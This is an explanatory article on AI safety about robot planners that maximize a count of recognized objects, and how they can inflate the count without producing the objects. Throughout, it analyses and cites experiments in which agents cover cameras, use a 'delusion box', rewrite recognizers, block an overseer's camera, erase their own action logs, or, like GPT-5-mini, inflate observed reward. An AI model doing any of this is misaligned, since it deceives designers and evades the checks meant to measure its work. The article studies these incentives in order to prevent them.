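# Planners that count inferred objects and can fool their own perception

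## What is a planner that counts the objects it recognizes?

Many robots plan in two layers. A neural network turns camera images into a short list of facts about objects, such as "the red block is on the table", and a search procedure then looks for a sequence of actions that will make a desired fact true. A planner that counts the objects it recognizes works the same way, but its goal is to make a number as large as possible. The designer picks a type of object, and the machine carries out the plan with the highest predicted count. Because the count comes from a camera and a neural network, some ways of raising it add no objects to the world. AI safety researchers have worried about this for more than a decade, and much of their discussion concerns an imaginary machine that makes diamonds.

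The machine comes from *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The task is to write a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The amount of diamond is precisely defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a whole history of the universe is scored by the total time, in the relativistic sense, that carbon atoms spend in that condition. The task doesn't require explaining human values to the machine, and its failures can't be due to a shortage of computing power. Yudkowsky still judged the problem extremely hard, and used it to argue that some of the difficulty of alignment has nothing to do with how complicated human values are. Much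 of the remaining difficulty is called ontology identification, which means finding what the goal refers to inside the agent's own model of the world.

### Why fix the list of object types in advance?

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains the difficulty using AIXI, a theoretical agent with far more computing power than any real machine. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input, and gives most weight to those that have predicted the input best. Even if the best program contained a perfect simulation of the room, nobody would know where in it to look for diamonds, because the program can store the room in any format. The designer knows the meaning only of the program's output, which predicts the bits that will arrive from the webcam. The designer therefore has to define AIXI's goal in terms of those bits, and a machine built to obtain pictures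 of diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

A fixed schema removes that obstacle. It is a fixed list of the object types, properties and relations that every model must use to describe the world. In Arbital's illustration, every model describes the world as atoms, always gives carbon the code 6, and lists the atoms each atom is bonded to. The goal is then a short routine that counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. The designer writes this routine once, in terms any chemist could check, and it runs on every future the agent predicts.

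Real matter, however, is quantum-mechanical, so no model in the classical-atom format would be true, and Arbital presents the scheme mainly to show how it would fail. A commenter under the entry called it an almost obvious dead end, even for diamonds, to "literally specify a model of the world and say what diamond is". The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought the diamond example was a strange way to attack it. The objection is strong against a schema meant to cover all of physics, but much weaker against a workshop robot, which needs a vocabulary for stones and trays but not for quarks. Engineers have recently built several planners with vocabularies of about that size.

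### From camera to score

One decision passes through six parts. A sensor, here a camera, delivers an image *o*. The recognizer *f*, a neural network, turns the image into values for the quantities in the schema. For counting diamonds on a tray, the schema needs little more than one schema variable, *N*, the actual number of diamonds there. The recognizer's value for *N* is the reading, *R* = *f*(*o*). The reading is a number in a computer's memory, and it matches *N* as long as the camera has a clear view and the recognizer makes no mistake. The camera and recognizer together form the perception layer.

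The world model takes over from there. Given the current values and a candidate action, it predicts the values that will hold afterwards. A fuller world model also predicts what the camera will deliver next. The planner runs many candidate plans through this model, a score function gives each predicted outcome a number, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest score:

*a*\* = the action or plan *a* for which Score(*a*) is greatest.

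In the simplest systems, the recognizer processes a single camera image at the start. From then on, the planner works only with imagined states, each of which the world model computes from the one before. Mistakes in recognizing the first image and omissions in the world model therefore affect the whole plan.

### Planners that already work this way

Four recent systems differ mainly in how much of the schema a human writes. For the Concept-Grounded World Models in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026), people write everything except the recognizer. In *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026), people also write the vocabulary, but the recognizer is a vision-language model, a large network that other developers have already trained on images and text. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), people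 supply only part of the vocabulary, and a vision-language model proposes the rest. In *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026), people supply no vocabulary, and the robot starts with a list of actions and a set of photographs. In the table below, a predicate is a property or relation that may or may not hold, such as "on the table".

| System | Fixed by hand | Learned | Where the state labels come from |
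|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Grounded World Models (Andreoni and colleagues) | Concepts, rules of change, goal | The recognizer | Yes/no answers about whole episodes, combined with the rules |
| SYMBOLIZER (Azirar and colleagues) | Object types, predicates, robot skills, simulator | Nothing new; the recognizer arrives trained | Up to ten worked examples in the prompt |
| From Pixels to Predicates (Athalye and colleagues) | Objects, robot skills, goal predicates | Further predicates, rules for actions | The vision-language model's own answers about the training images |
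| STRIPS-WM (Ajith and Chamzas) | The list of actions | States, predicates, rules for actions, the recognizer | A map of states that the system built from the images |

The appeal of the design is clearest when people write the concepts and rules by hand. In one of the grid worlds that Andreoni and colleagues use, the concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door, and each concept has a truth value between 0 and 1 in each cell. Rules in temporal logic state how the world changes. For example, an agent that moves right will be in the next cell one step later if that cell has no wall. The recognizer learns from yes-or-no labels for whole episodes, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, without being told where the agent is in any image. Training pushes it to assign concepts to pixels in a way that fits both the labels and the rules. To plan, the system freezes the recognizer,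 applies it to the first image, and adjusts the actions until the goal formula is as true as possible in the imagined states. In a sliding puzzle, it solved every test instance even when the plan could be no longer than the shortest solution, while a rival model with no hand-written concepts solved 3.6 percent. The same recognizer also works for a new goal or new rules of motion, as long as the concepts stay the same.

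SYMBOLIZER comes closer to the diamond counter, because its score is a count. The planner searches through states that a simulator generates and prefers those with the fewest unmet goal conditions. Azirar and colleagues turn the object types and predicates into software templates, and the vision-language model can output only entries that fit them. This rules out badly formed facts but not false ones. On real photographs of blocks, the two Gemini models they tried recovered the predicates perfectly, but in a simulated kitchen the better one scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and invented facts and has a maximum of 1. The framework as described attaches a probability to each fact, but the version they built sets every probability to 0 or 1, so the planner treats each reading as certain.

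Athalye and colleagues tested their method on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The user names the objects and supplies the predicates used to state goals, such as "inside container". Given as few as six human demonstrations, the vision-language model proposes further predicates, more than a hundred in most domains, and marks each one true, false or unknown in every image. An optimization step keeps the handful that make planning efficient, and the system uses the marks to work out what each skill requires and what it changes. Spot succeeded in all 15 trials of a table-cleaning task and in 10 of 15 with a juicer. Athalye and colleagues reviewed the real-world failures by hand and found that in every one, the system had learned a correct model but the vision-language model misread a predicate at test time.

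STRIPS-WM has the least human input. The training data are triples: an image, the number of an action, and the image afterwards. A network compresses the images into discrete codes, the codes become the nodes of a graph, and a constraint solver gives each node a row of yes/no predicates (35 of them for a table-setting task) together with preconditions and effects for each of the 70 actions. Only then does the system train its image recognizer, with those rows as the correct answers. The recognizer thus learns from labels that the system produced itself, a loop with its own ways of going wrong. The learned predicates have no human names, so nobody can write "maximize diamonds" in them, and the user states a goal by supplying a photograph of it. Much of what made a fixed schema attractive has gone, although the schema still stays fixed once training ends. (Some systems let it grow during use,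 as *SCOPE* (2026) does when its agent explores.)

Ajith and Chamzas report that the recognizer was right every time on the 101 arrangements the system had learned, and 99.7 percent of the time when they shifted the camera and added other disturbances. Recognition became unreliable when a fumbled grasp left an object between two of the standard places, an arrangement outside the 101, and the robot did not recover. In their planning tests, they counted a plan as a success only if it reached the true goal state in a reference map of the task, not just the goal in the learned model. A robot at work has no such map and must judge its progress by its own readings.

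### Four ways to raise the count

When a planner relies on a reading in place of the fact it is meant to measure, the designer has to ask what else could change that reading. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of a designer who wants one apricot on a plate. The machine receives a video feed, plus a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot there and presses a button. The designer intends the machine to earn the reward by putting a real apricot on the plate, but a capable enough machine could also make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change the connection between the button and the signal it receives, or place a television screen in front of the camera. In a planner that counts recognized objects, a neural network replaces the observer, and these routes can be grouped by the part of the pipeline they act on.

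- **Make diamonds.** *N* goes up, the image shows the new stones, and the reading follows.
- **Make decoys.** The robot puts glass stones on the tray. The camera delivers an accurate picture of what is there, and the recognizer mistakes the glass for diamond.
- **Alter what the sensor receives.** A picture over the lens, a screen in front of it or a spliced cable will do. The recognizer may be in perfect order, since the image it gets really does show diamonds.
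- **Alter the recognizer.** The robot changes the network's parameters, retrains it on mislabelled images or overwrites the number it outputs. Neither the tray nor the image has to change.

Decoys, altered sensors and altered recognizers are all perception tampering because they raise the reading, or the agent's belief about *N*, without producing the intended objects. They call for different precautions. For example, a second camera would expose a picture over the first camera's lens, but if the decoys were glass stones, it would only send the recognizer another accurate image of them.

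Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that a machine will avoid these routes. Arbital illustrates why with a toy model. During training, the designer confines the agent's actions to a narrow range where the reward agrees exactly with the real goal. When the range later widens, parts of the environment that had never varied can now vary, and some of them yield the reward more often and more easily than the real goal does. Arbital presents this as an untested proposal for an experiment, so it shows how the correlation between reward and goal could break, but not how often this happens.

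A planner can alter its recognizer as part of ordinary planning, without the robot breaking into its own computer. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026) built a block-stacking planner, described in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, in which the optimization that chooses the actions also adjusts the recognizer's parameters to correct misreadings. On 100 problems with blurred images, this raised the share of valid plans from 59 to 83 percent. They checked the plans by executing them under the actual rules from the actual starting position, so the gain is real. The optimization could in principle also lower the planner's error by making the recognizer read the starting and goal images alike while every block stays where it is. Wei and AbdAlmageed limit such changes with a penalty that grows as the readings move away from their initial values.

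The planner in the grid worlds of Andreoni and colleagues is unusual because its recognizer stays frozen during planning and no concept in its schema stands for the camera. It therefore cannot represent a covered lens or plan to cover one. Leaving the camera out of the schema keeps the planner from fooling its own perception only while the robot has no action that affects the camera.

### A tray, a camera and a sticker

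A small example lets us compare designs by arithmetic. A robot stands over an empty tray that has room for 10 stones. A camera points down at the tray, and the recognizer reports how many diamonds are in the image. The robot has time for one of two actions. MAKE produces two real diamonds and puts them on the tray. STICKER covers the lens with a picture of a tray holding 10 diamonds.

| Action | Diamonds on the tray afterwards (*N*) | Reading afterwards (*R*) |
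|---|---|---|
| MAKE | 2 | 2 |
| STICKER | 0 | 10 |

The designer wants diamonds and so prefers MAKE. The robot's action depends on the score, and "maximize the number of diamonds on the tray" is vague enough that a programmer could turn it into at least three different scores.

The future reading is the number *R* that the recognizer will report after the action. It is the easiest quantity to program because the software already produces that number.

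The future belief is the agent's probability distribution over the possible values of *N* after it has acted and received the new image. The average of this distribution is the agent's estimate of *N*, and it can serve as the score. For example, if the agent gives a 50% probability to two diamonds and 50% to none, its estimate is one. The estimate may differ from the reading because the agent can take into account what it has just done as well as the new image.

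The present forecast is also an average over possible values of *N*, but the agent computes it before acting. It uses the world model to predict how many diamonds will be on the tray after each possible action, and compares those predictions to choose one.

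## What is the best plan when the goal is the recognizer's output?

If the score is the future reading, STICKER beats MAKE by 10 to 2, and the robot covers its own lens.

Every part of the robot works correctly. The recognizer counts the diamonds in the image it receives, the world model predicts that count, and the search finds the plan with the highest score. The designer asked for the highest reading, and STICKER produces it. A more accurate world model can make the result worse. If the model leaves out the lens, STICKER scores 0 and the robot makes diamonds. If engineers then improve the model to predict the camera's image when a picture covers the lens, the robot chooses STICKER under the same score function.

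Even an unreliable sticker can beat MAKE. If it stays on with probability *p* and otherwise falls off, its expected reading is 10*p*, which is higher than MAKE's 2 when *p* exceeds one fifth. MAKE can catch up if the robot has five turns and only the last reading counts, because five rounds of MAKE fill the tray and tie with the sticker at 10. But if the score is the sum of the readings after every turn, MAKE scores 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 and the sticker scores 50.

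The robot at the tray searches through predicted outcomes and compares them by the reading itself, so the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't apply to it. That essay argues that an agent trained with rewards need not become an agent that seeks reward, but a note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior after each reward without searching through predicted outcomes. Trained networks can also tamper when tampering is a poor plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with a common policy-gradient method filled up their own reward signal and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked.

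### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the general case with idealized agents modelled on AIXI. They split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box that stands between that world and the agent. The box is a function *d*. It takes the observation *o*ᵉ that the inner environment sends out and returns the observation *o* that the agent receives:

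*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ)

The agent itself chooses *d*. Each of its actions has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider a box sufficiently probable for their arguments to hold. The sticker is a crude delusion box with a single program, which replaces every image with a picture of 10 diamonds.

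The four agents placed in front of the box all plan in the same way and differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

The **reinforcement-learning agent** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximizes the sum over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let *p* be its probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Per step, the two options are then worth:

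- using the box: at least *p* × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box
- leaving it alone: at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1, even if honest work earns full reward in a world without a box

The first exceeds the second when *p* > 1 − *p*(1 − *r*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(2 − *r*) > 1, so the agent uses the box once

*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. It falls to one half if honest work gets no reward and approaches 1 as the reward for honest work approaches the full reward. The threshold is below 1 for any *r* below 1, so an agent that keeps finding evidence of a real box will eventually cross it.

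The formula gives an upper bound on the agent's switching threshold, which may be much lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAKE's reading of 2 out of 10 is *r* = 0.2, so the formula gives 1/1.8, or about 56 percent. The direct calculation for the tray gave only 20 percent. The formula's figure is higher because Ring and Orseau credit honest work with full reward whenever there is no box, whereas the robot's calculation gives MAKE a reading of 2 whether or not the sticker would have held.

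The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with every step of delay. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal takes *k* steps, and actually reaching the goal takes *l* steps. Using the box to play the short sequence is worth at least *p* × 2⁻ᵏ, while actually reaching the goal is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 2ᵏ⁻ˡ. If *k* is 1 and *l* is 4, this threshold is one eighth, and each additional step needed to actually reach the goal halves it.

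The **prediction-seeking agent** scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A good predictor makes fewer mistakes in learning an environment that it considered more likely at the start. "Some environment with a delusion box" is more likely at the start than the particular complicated world the agent inhabits, so the agent becomes convinced that there is a box before it has learned the rest of the world. It can then have the box produce a repetitive sequence and predict it perfectly.

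Only the **knowledge-seeking agent** abstains from using the delusion box. It tries to reach, at some distant time, the history of observations that it initially considered least probable, because improbable observations rule out the most rival theories of the world. A program that the agent wrote for the box can't surprise it, and the program's output fits every environment with a delusion box equally well. Observations from the inner environment can still rule out theories, so constant use of the box would keep the agent from its goal. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the box can't generate all observations at random with equal probability and that the agent can't predict the environment. Even when both hold, the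 agent is little help to someone who wants diamonds, since its only reason to make any is what it would learn from doing so.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" and reserve "theorems" and "proofs" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2011) also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. He points out that they don't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so a better method of prediction would not remove the problem. His paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing the goal from the inferred state of the world.

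Stricter assumptions allow a complete proof that tampering is the best plan. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent whose reward depends only on its observations and lies between 0 and 1. They assume that a tampering action is always available and always yields 1, while honest actions never yield more than some cap *c* below 1. An agent that tampers at every step gets the maximum reward. One that starts with an honest action loses at least 1 − *c* on that step and can't make it up later, because no action yields more than 1. Tampering is therefore strictly better in every state, however heavily the agent discounts the future. With one turn at the tray, *c* is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8, or eight diamonds on the reading. The cap assumption fails in the five-turn version, where honest actions can fill the tray.

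### Fake diamonds taped to the lens

The delusion box is all-powerful and sits outside the physical world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a more ordinary version in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and it must bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four squares, above and to the right of itself. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area in the latest observation.

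Two squares on the board change what the agent sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and the other adds fake rocks. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, since they move with the agent. A fifth picture makes all of them fall off. The honest solution is one step up and one to the right. But the agent gets the highest reward by visiting the fake-diamond square until all four visible squares show diamonds, then walking to the goal area to look at it.

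Their tool for analyzing such cases is the causal influence diagram. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for the quantities it maximizes, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Changing something can serve as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the gridworld, two such paths matter:

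- action → positions of the diamonds → observation → reward
- action → pictures on the lens → observation → reward

Everitt and colleagues write the second path as *A*₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → *O*₂ → *R*₂, where Θᴼ describes how the relevant facts about the world translate into an observation. They count a change in Θᴼ as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designer intended, because some changes are harmless, as when a robot turns its head. In the tray example, the sticker corresponds to the pictures and the reading to the reward. Both paths pass through the image, and a score computed from the image alone is the same for 10 real diamonds as for a picture of them.

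A path in the diagram shows only that the agent could gain by tampering. If the sticker showed a single diamond, the arrows would be the same, but MAKE would win by 2 to 1. A missing path is stronger evidence, because it rules out the incentive. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) draw one diagram in which no arrow leads from observations to reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying what it sees. Adding that arrow creates the incentive. They then ran planners in gridworlds with a square that made everything look like gold. Planners with a short horizon sometimes missed the square, while those that looked far enough ahead consistently used it.

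### When tampering blinds the robot

The sticker also stops the robot from seeing its surroundings. If the planner and the score use the same camera, the image also affects later scores because the robot uses it to choose its next action. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this need for information "somewhat" reduces the incentive to tamper.

How much the best plan relies on tampering depends on what the robot still needs to see. Suppose the robot works for 10 rounds, someone empties the tray after each, and the score is the sum of the 10 readings. Making diamonds earns 2 per round. The sticker earns 10 per round, but it can't be removed, and it blinds the robot because the robot and the recognizer share a camera. A forklift passes between rounds. A robot that can see it moves aside, but a blind robot has only a 50 percent chance of surviving each pass, and a wrecked robot scores nothing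 more. Making diamonds in every round earns 20, while applying the sticker in the first round earns an expected 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which comes to just under 20. The best plan is to make diamonds for seven rounds and apply the sticker in the eighth, for an expected 14 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 31.5, so sharing a camera delays the tampering but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau expect something similar when they allow the environment to alter or delete the agent's code. The goal-seeking agent must now watch for threats, which it can't do while the box replaces its observations. It may pursue the real goal instead, or it may first make itself safe, for example by hiding or eliminating the threats, and then use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent faces less of a conflict because its reward is a separate part of the observation, so it can overwrite the reward and still see everything else.

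A robot loses no reward by blinding itself if it no longer needs to see. In a gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. A bucket over its head makes all the plants look watered, so an agent wearing it doesn't need to find the dry ones. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of this task to the language model GPT-5-mini, which averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden measure of plants actually watered.

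If the score instead has its own camera, the robot can put the sticker on that lens and watch for the forklift with the other camera. It then survives all 10 rounds and scores 100, compared with 20 for honest work, so it no longer has any reason to wait until the eighth round. Everitt and colleagues also conclude from their diagram that separate observations remove the restraint and increase the net incentive to tamper.

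Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), *MONA*, comes close to this arrangement. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push one box in front of the lens and then push both boxes into the hole. The second box earns another point, while using all 50 steps of an episode loses only half a point, so blocking the camera raises the agent's score whenever the agent can manage it. The camera ends the episode rather than calculating the score, but blocking it still doesn't affect the agent's own view of the board, because the agent doesn't depend on the camera to see. Planners that looked one step ahead, guided by a simulated overseer's advice, did not block the camera, while those with longer horizons learned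 to block it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the project's released data that a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ended up using the trick 91.5 percent of the time.

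## Does the incentive disappear when the goal is a belief about hidden objects?

The agents that used the delusion box all had goals defined by their observations. An obvious fix is Hibbard's model-based utility. The robot would score the diamonds it infers are there and ignore the number its recognizer will report. This works in the tray case, provided certain conditions hold on when the robot makes the inference, what it remembers, and how the score treats uncertainty.

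### Infer first, then score

Hibbard's agent arrives at a score in two steps. It searches for the model of the world that best explains everything it has done and observed, with a preference for simpler models. The model keeps track of hidden states, which are facts about the world that the agent may not observe directly. The agent then scores those hidden states. Its history seldom pins them down completely, so it averages over the possibilities:

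*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the chosen model, and the sum runs over every sequence of hidden states *z* that the model allows. At the tray, the relevant hidden state is *N*, and the score is the agent's estimate of *N*.

Hibbard took the idea from introspection. Hibbard couldn't see the household's dogs while writing, but was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and therefore judged them reasonably happy. A film gives its viewers false observations, but viewers who know it is a film don't revise their beliefs about the real world.

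Designers already used goals of this kind for agents with hand-built world models. Hibbard extended them to agents that learn their models, which means the designer has to write the goal before the model exists. In Hibbard's approach, the designer writes a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent later matches it to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. A fixed schema makes this matching unnecessary, because every model has a variable for the number of diamonds from the start.

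### Three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example is a tiny world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either true or false. At every step they change as follows:

- *s* becomes true if exactly one of the old *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.
- *r* takes the old value of *s*.
- *v* takes the old value of *r*.

The agent receives one observation of *s* and one of *v*, but none of *r*. It can overwrite both observations with values it chooses, which gives it a small delusion box. At each step it also guesses *r*, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

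The agent must discover that *r* exists before it can pursue this goal, so Hibbard gives it a training period. Apart from occasional random slips, the two observations normally repeat a cycle of seven pairs of values. The observations are true-or-false variables with only four combinations between them, too few to keep track of seven steps. If the agent briefly overwrites them, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so the count must be stored elsewhere in the world. Explaining this takes at least three hidden variables. Hibbard ran a short program over 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules fitted. The designer had defined the goal as guessing the variable that neither observation shows, which the agent can now identify as *r*.

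Hibbard then proves that the trained agent does not tamper with its observations. The agent's expected score is the probability it gives to the value it guesses, so its highest possible expected score is the larger of P(*r* is true) and P(*r* is false). If the agent knows nothing about *r*, both are one half. To score higher, it needs one of them to be close to 1, which requires it to keep observing. The score isn't calculated from the observations, so overwriting them would only make the agent's guesses worse.

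A short lapse in observation lowers the agent's accuracy very little. An agent that saw *s* one step ago knows *r* exactly, because *r* is a copy of the old *s*. By Hibbard's rules, its guess is right 99 percent of the time after one unseen step, about 96 percent after seven and about 66 percent after 100. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts the accuracy at 0.99 for an agent that looks, slightly less than the rules imply, and 0.5 for one that overwrites.) But even a tiny loss of accuracy makes overwriting the worse choice when it brings no gain.

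In a second example, the agent can observe the variable it cares about but has to predict it one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that observes the variable predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, averaging 0.875. An agent that always overwrites the observation averages 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a theorem about a broad class of agents, and that the method fails in a world where nothing matches the designer's description. The argument also depends on the random slips. Without them, an agent that had learned the rules and the current state could predict *r* forever without another observation, so it would have no reason to keep looking, although it would still gain nothing by overwriting. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* replies that the real universe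 is random enough to prevent perfect prediction.

A more important difference between a diamond counter and Hibbard's agents is that his agents earn points for correct guesses, so they always need accurate information. A diamond counter earns points for diamonds, so knowing for certain that the tray is empty is useful to it only if that helps it make more. The case against STICKER must therefore show instead that covering the lens doesn't raise the estimate of *N*.

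### Judging the future by present beliefs

The robot could score a plan by its present forecast of *N* or by the belief about *N* it will hold later. In the 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues argue that only an agent that scores its future beliefs has a reason to tamper with them. Their agent runs its world model forward under each possible policy and adds up the rewards of the predicted states. If the gridworld had a device that edits the agent's beliefs, an accurate model would predict that using it leaves the diamonds where they are, so a plan that gathers diamonds would score higher.

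Everitt and colleagues compare belief tampering to the experience machine imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which offers people the belief that the world is perfect. They explain that a programmer could build an agent that would accept the offer by replacing the predicted states of the world with predictions of the agent's own "mental states" and rewarding the beliefs in those states.

Hibbard (2013) gives a human parallel in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. People who foresee that methamphetamine addiction would stop them caring about their health and families have a reason to refuse the drug, because they judge that future by what they care about today. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* expresses the same rule in its notation with a utility function that takes two histories. The agent learns its model from the real history so far and uses that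 model to evaluate an imagined history that continues into the future.

Judging the future by a present standard doesn't remove the incentive if the standard applies only to images. Everitt and colleagues cite Dewey, who described observation-utility maximization in 2011. An agent of this kind predicts the history of actions and observations that each plan would produce, then evaluates that history with its current utility function, even if the plan would replace that function.

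The difference appears if the robot at the tray gets a third action, REWRITE, which makes the recognizer report 10 diamonds regardless of the camera image.

| What the robot scores | MAKE | STICKER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future reading | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The current recognizer's count in the predicted image | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| The present forecast of *N* | 2 | 0 | 0 |

REWRITE doesn't fool the current recognizer, because the predicted image still shows an empty tray, but STICKER does, because the predicted image shows 10 diamonds. A designer could add a rule that gives no credit after STICKER, since an observation-utility function can also take the agent's actions into account. In their 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a function of the whole history can always avoid the problem by rewarding the agent only for following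 that policy. They add that anyone able to write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

### Why a picture can't raise the average estimate

Under certain conditions, even a robot that scores its future estimate has nothing to gain from the sticker. Let *h* be its history so far, *a* the action it is considering and *o* the image it will receive afterwards. *N* is the number of diamonds on the tray when the image arrives. After seeing the image, the robot's estimate will be E[*N* | *h*, *a*, *o*], the average of *N* given everything it then knows. It can't yet know which image will arrive, so it weights each possible estimate by the probability of the image:

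Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × E[*N* | *h*, *a*, *o*]

Each estimate is itself a sum, Σₙ *n* × P(*n* | *h*, *a*, *o*). Multiplying P(*n* | *h*, *a*, *o*) by P(*o* | *h*, *a*) gives the joint probability of the number *n* and the image *o*. Adding up over all images removes *o* and leaves P(*n* | *h*, *a*). The whole expression therefore equals

Σₙ *n* × P(*n* | *h*, *a*) = E[*N* | *h*, *a*],

which is the present forecast. For a fixed action, the expected future estimate of *N* equals the present forecast of *N*.

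Suppose MAKE now produces four diamonds half the time and none otherwise. The robot's forecast is 2. With a clear camera, its later estimate will be 4 or 0, with equal probability. With a blurred camera that identifies the outcome correctly 80 percent of the time, the estimate will be 3.2 or 0.8. With no camera, it will stay at 2. The average estimate is 2 in every case.

Economists use the same fact in the theory of persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that evidence can produce any distribution of a rational person's beliefs whose average equals the prior belief. In that model, the evidence reveals the state of the world without changing it. The robot's actions can change *N*, so the prior belief has to be the forecast of *N* for the particular action. MAKE can raise the estimate from 0 to 2 because it first raises the forecast.

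STICKER leaves the forecast at 0. The robot expects an image of 10 diamonds, but it knows that it has covered the lens and that the same image would arrive whatever was on the tray. The image is therefore no evidence about the tray and doesn't change the robot's estimate. MAKE scores higher, with a forecast of 2.

A sticker that is more likely to stay on doesn't help, because it still scores 0. Over five turns, the sticker's score falls from 50 to 0, while making diamonds still scores 30. The robot that worked for 10 rounds beside a forklift no longer uses the sticker in the eighth round, because seven rounds of work followed by the sticker would score 14, compared with 20 for working throughout.

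The derivation requires the robot to remember what it did and to update its beliefs with the same model it uses to plan. Hibbard's formula meets both requirements, since it uses one model to predict and interpret observations, and its history includes the agent's actions. Hibbard insisted on including the actions. Without them, the agent couldn't account for having blocked its own view.

### When the sticker wins again

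An engineer might use separate models for planning and for updating beliefs. The planner's model could include the lens and predict correctly that STICKER will produce an image of 10 diamonds. The program that updates the robot's beliefs could be simpler and assume that the lens is always clear, so it would estimate from the image that there are 10 diamonds on the tray. A planner that knew how this program worked would predict that estimate. If its score were the future belief, it would choose STICKER by 10 to 2.

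Forgetting has the same effect, even when one model does both jobs. Suppose that STICKER also deletes the record that the robot applied it. Afterwards the robot assumes that its log is complete, finds no sticker in it and concludes that the lens is clear. It can then explain the image only by 10 diamonds on the tray, perhaps from a delivery, so STICKER scores 10 again. If the robot instead gave a 1 percent probability, after seeing the image, to a forgotten sticker on an empty tray, it would still estimate 9.9 diamonds. A robot that scores its future beliefs would therefore prefer this sticker to one that left the log intact.

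The present forecast for STICKER is still 0 in both cases, because the robot makes it while it still knows what it is about to do. A robot that scores the forecast also has a reason to protect its memory. If it has five turns to fill the tray and fools itself on the first, it will later believe that the tray is full, stop working and finish with no diamonds, whereas steady work would have produced 10.

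Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a causal influence diagram that has a node for the agent's memory. The only path from the memory to a later reward passes through the agent's own next action. Changing the memory can therefore increase that reward only by helping the agent choose that action, so the agent has a reason to make its memory more informative. They say the diagram covers many types of belief tampering, but not all.

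### Can the score read the belief?

Scoring a belief also requires a program that interprets it correctly. Many agents summarize their history in a belief state, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that stores "90 percent likely to be state 1, 10 percent state 2" as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the agent might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the old format would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed.

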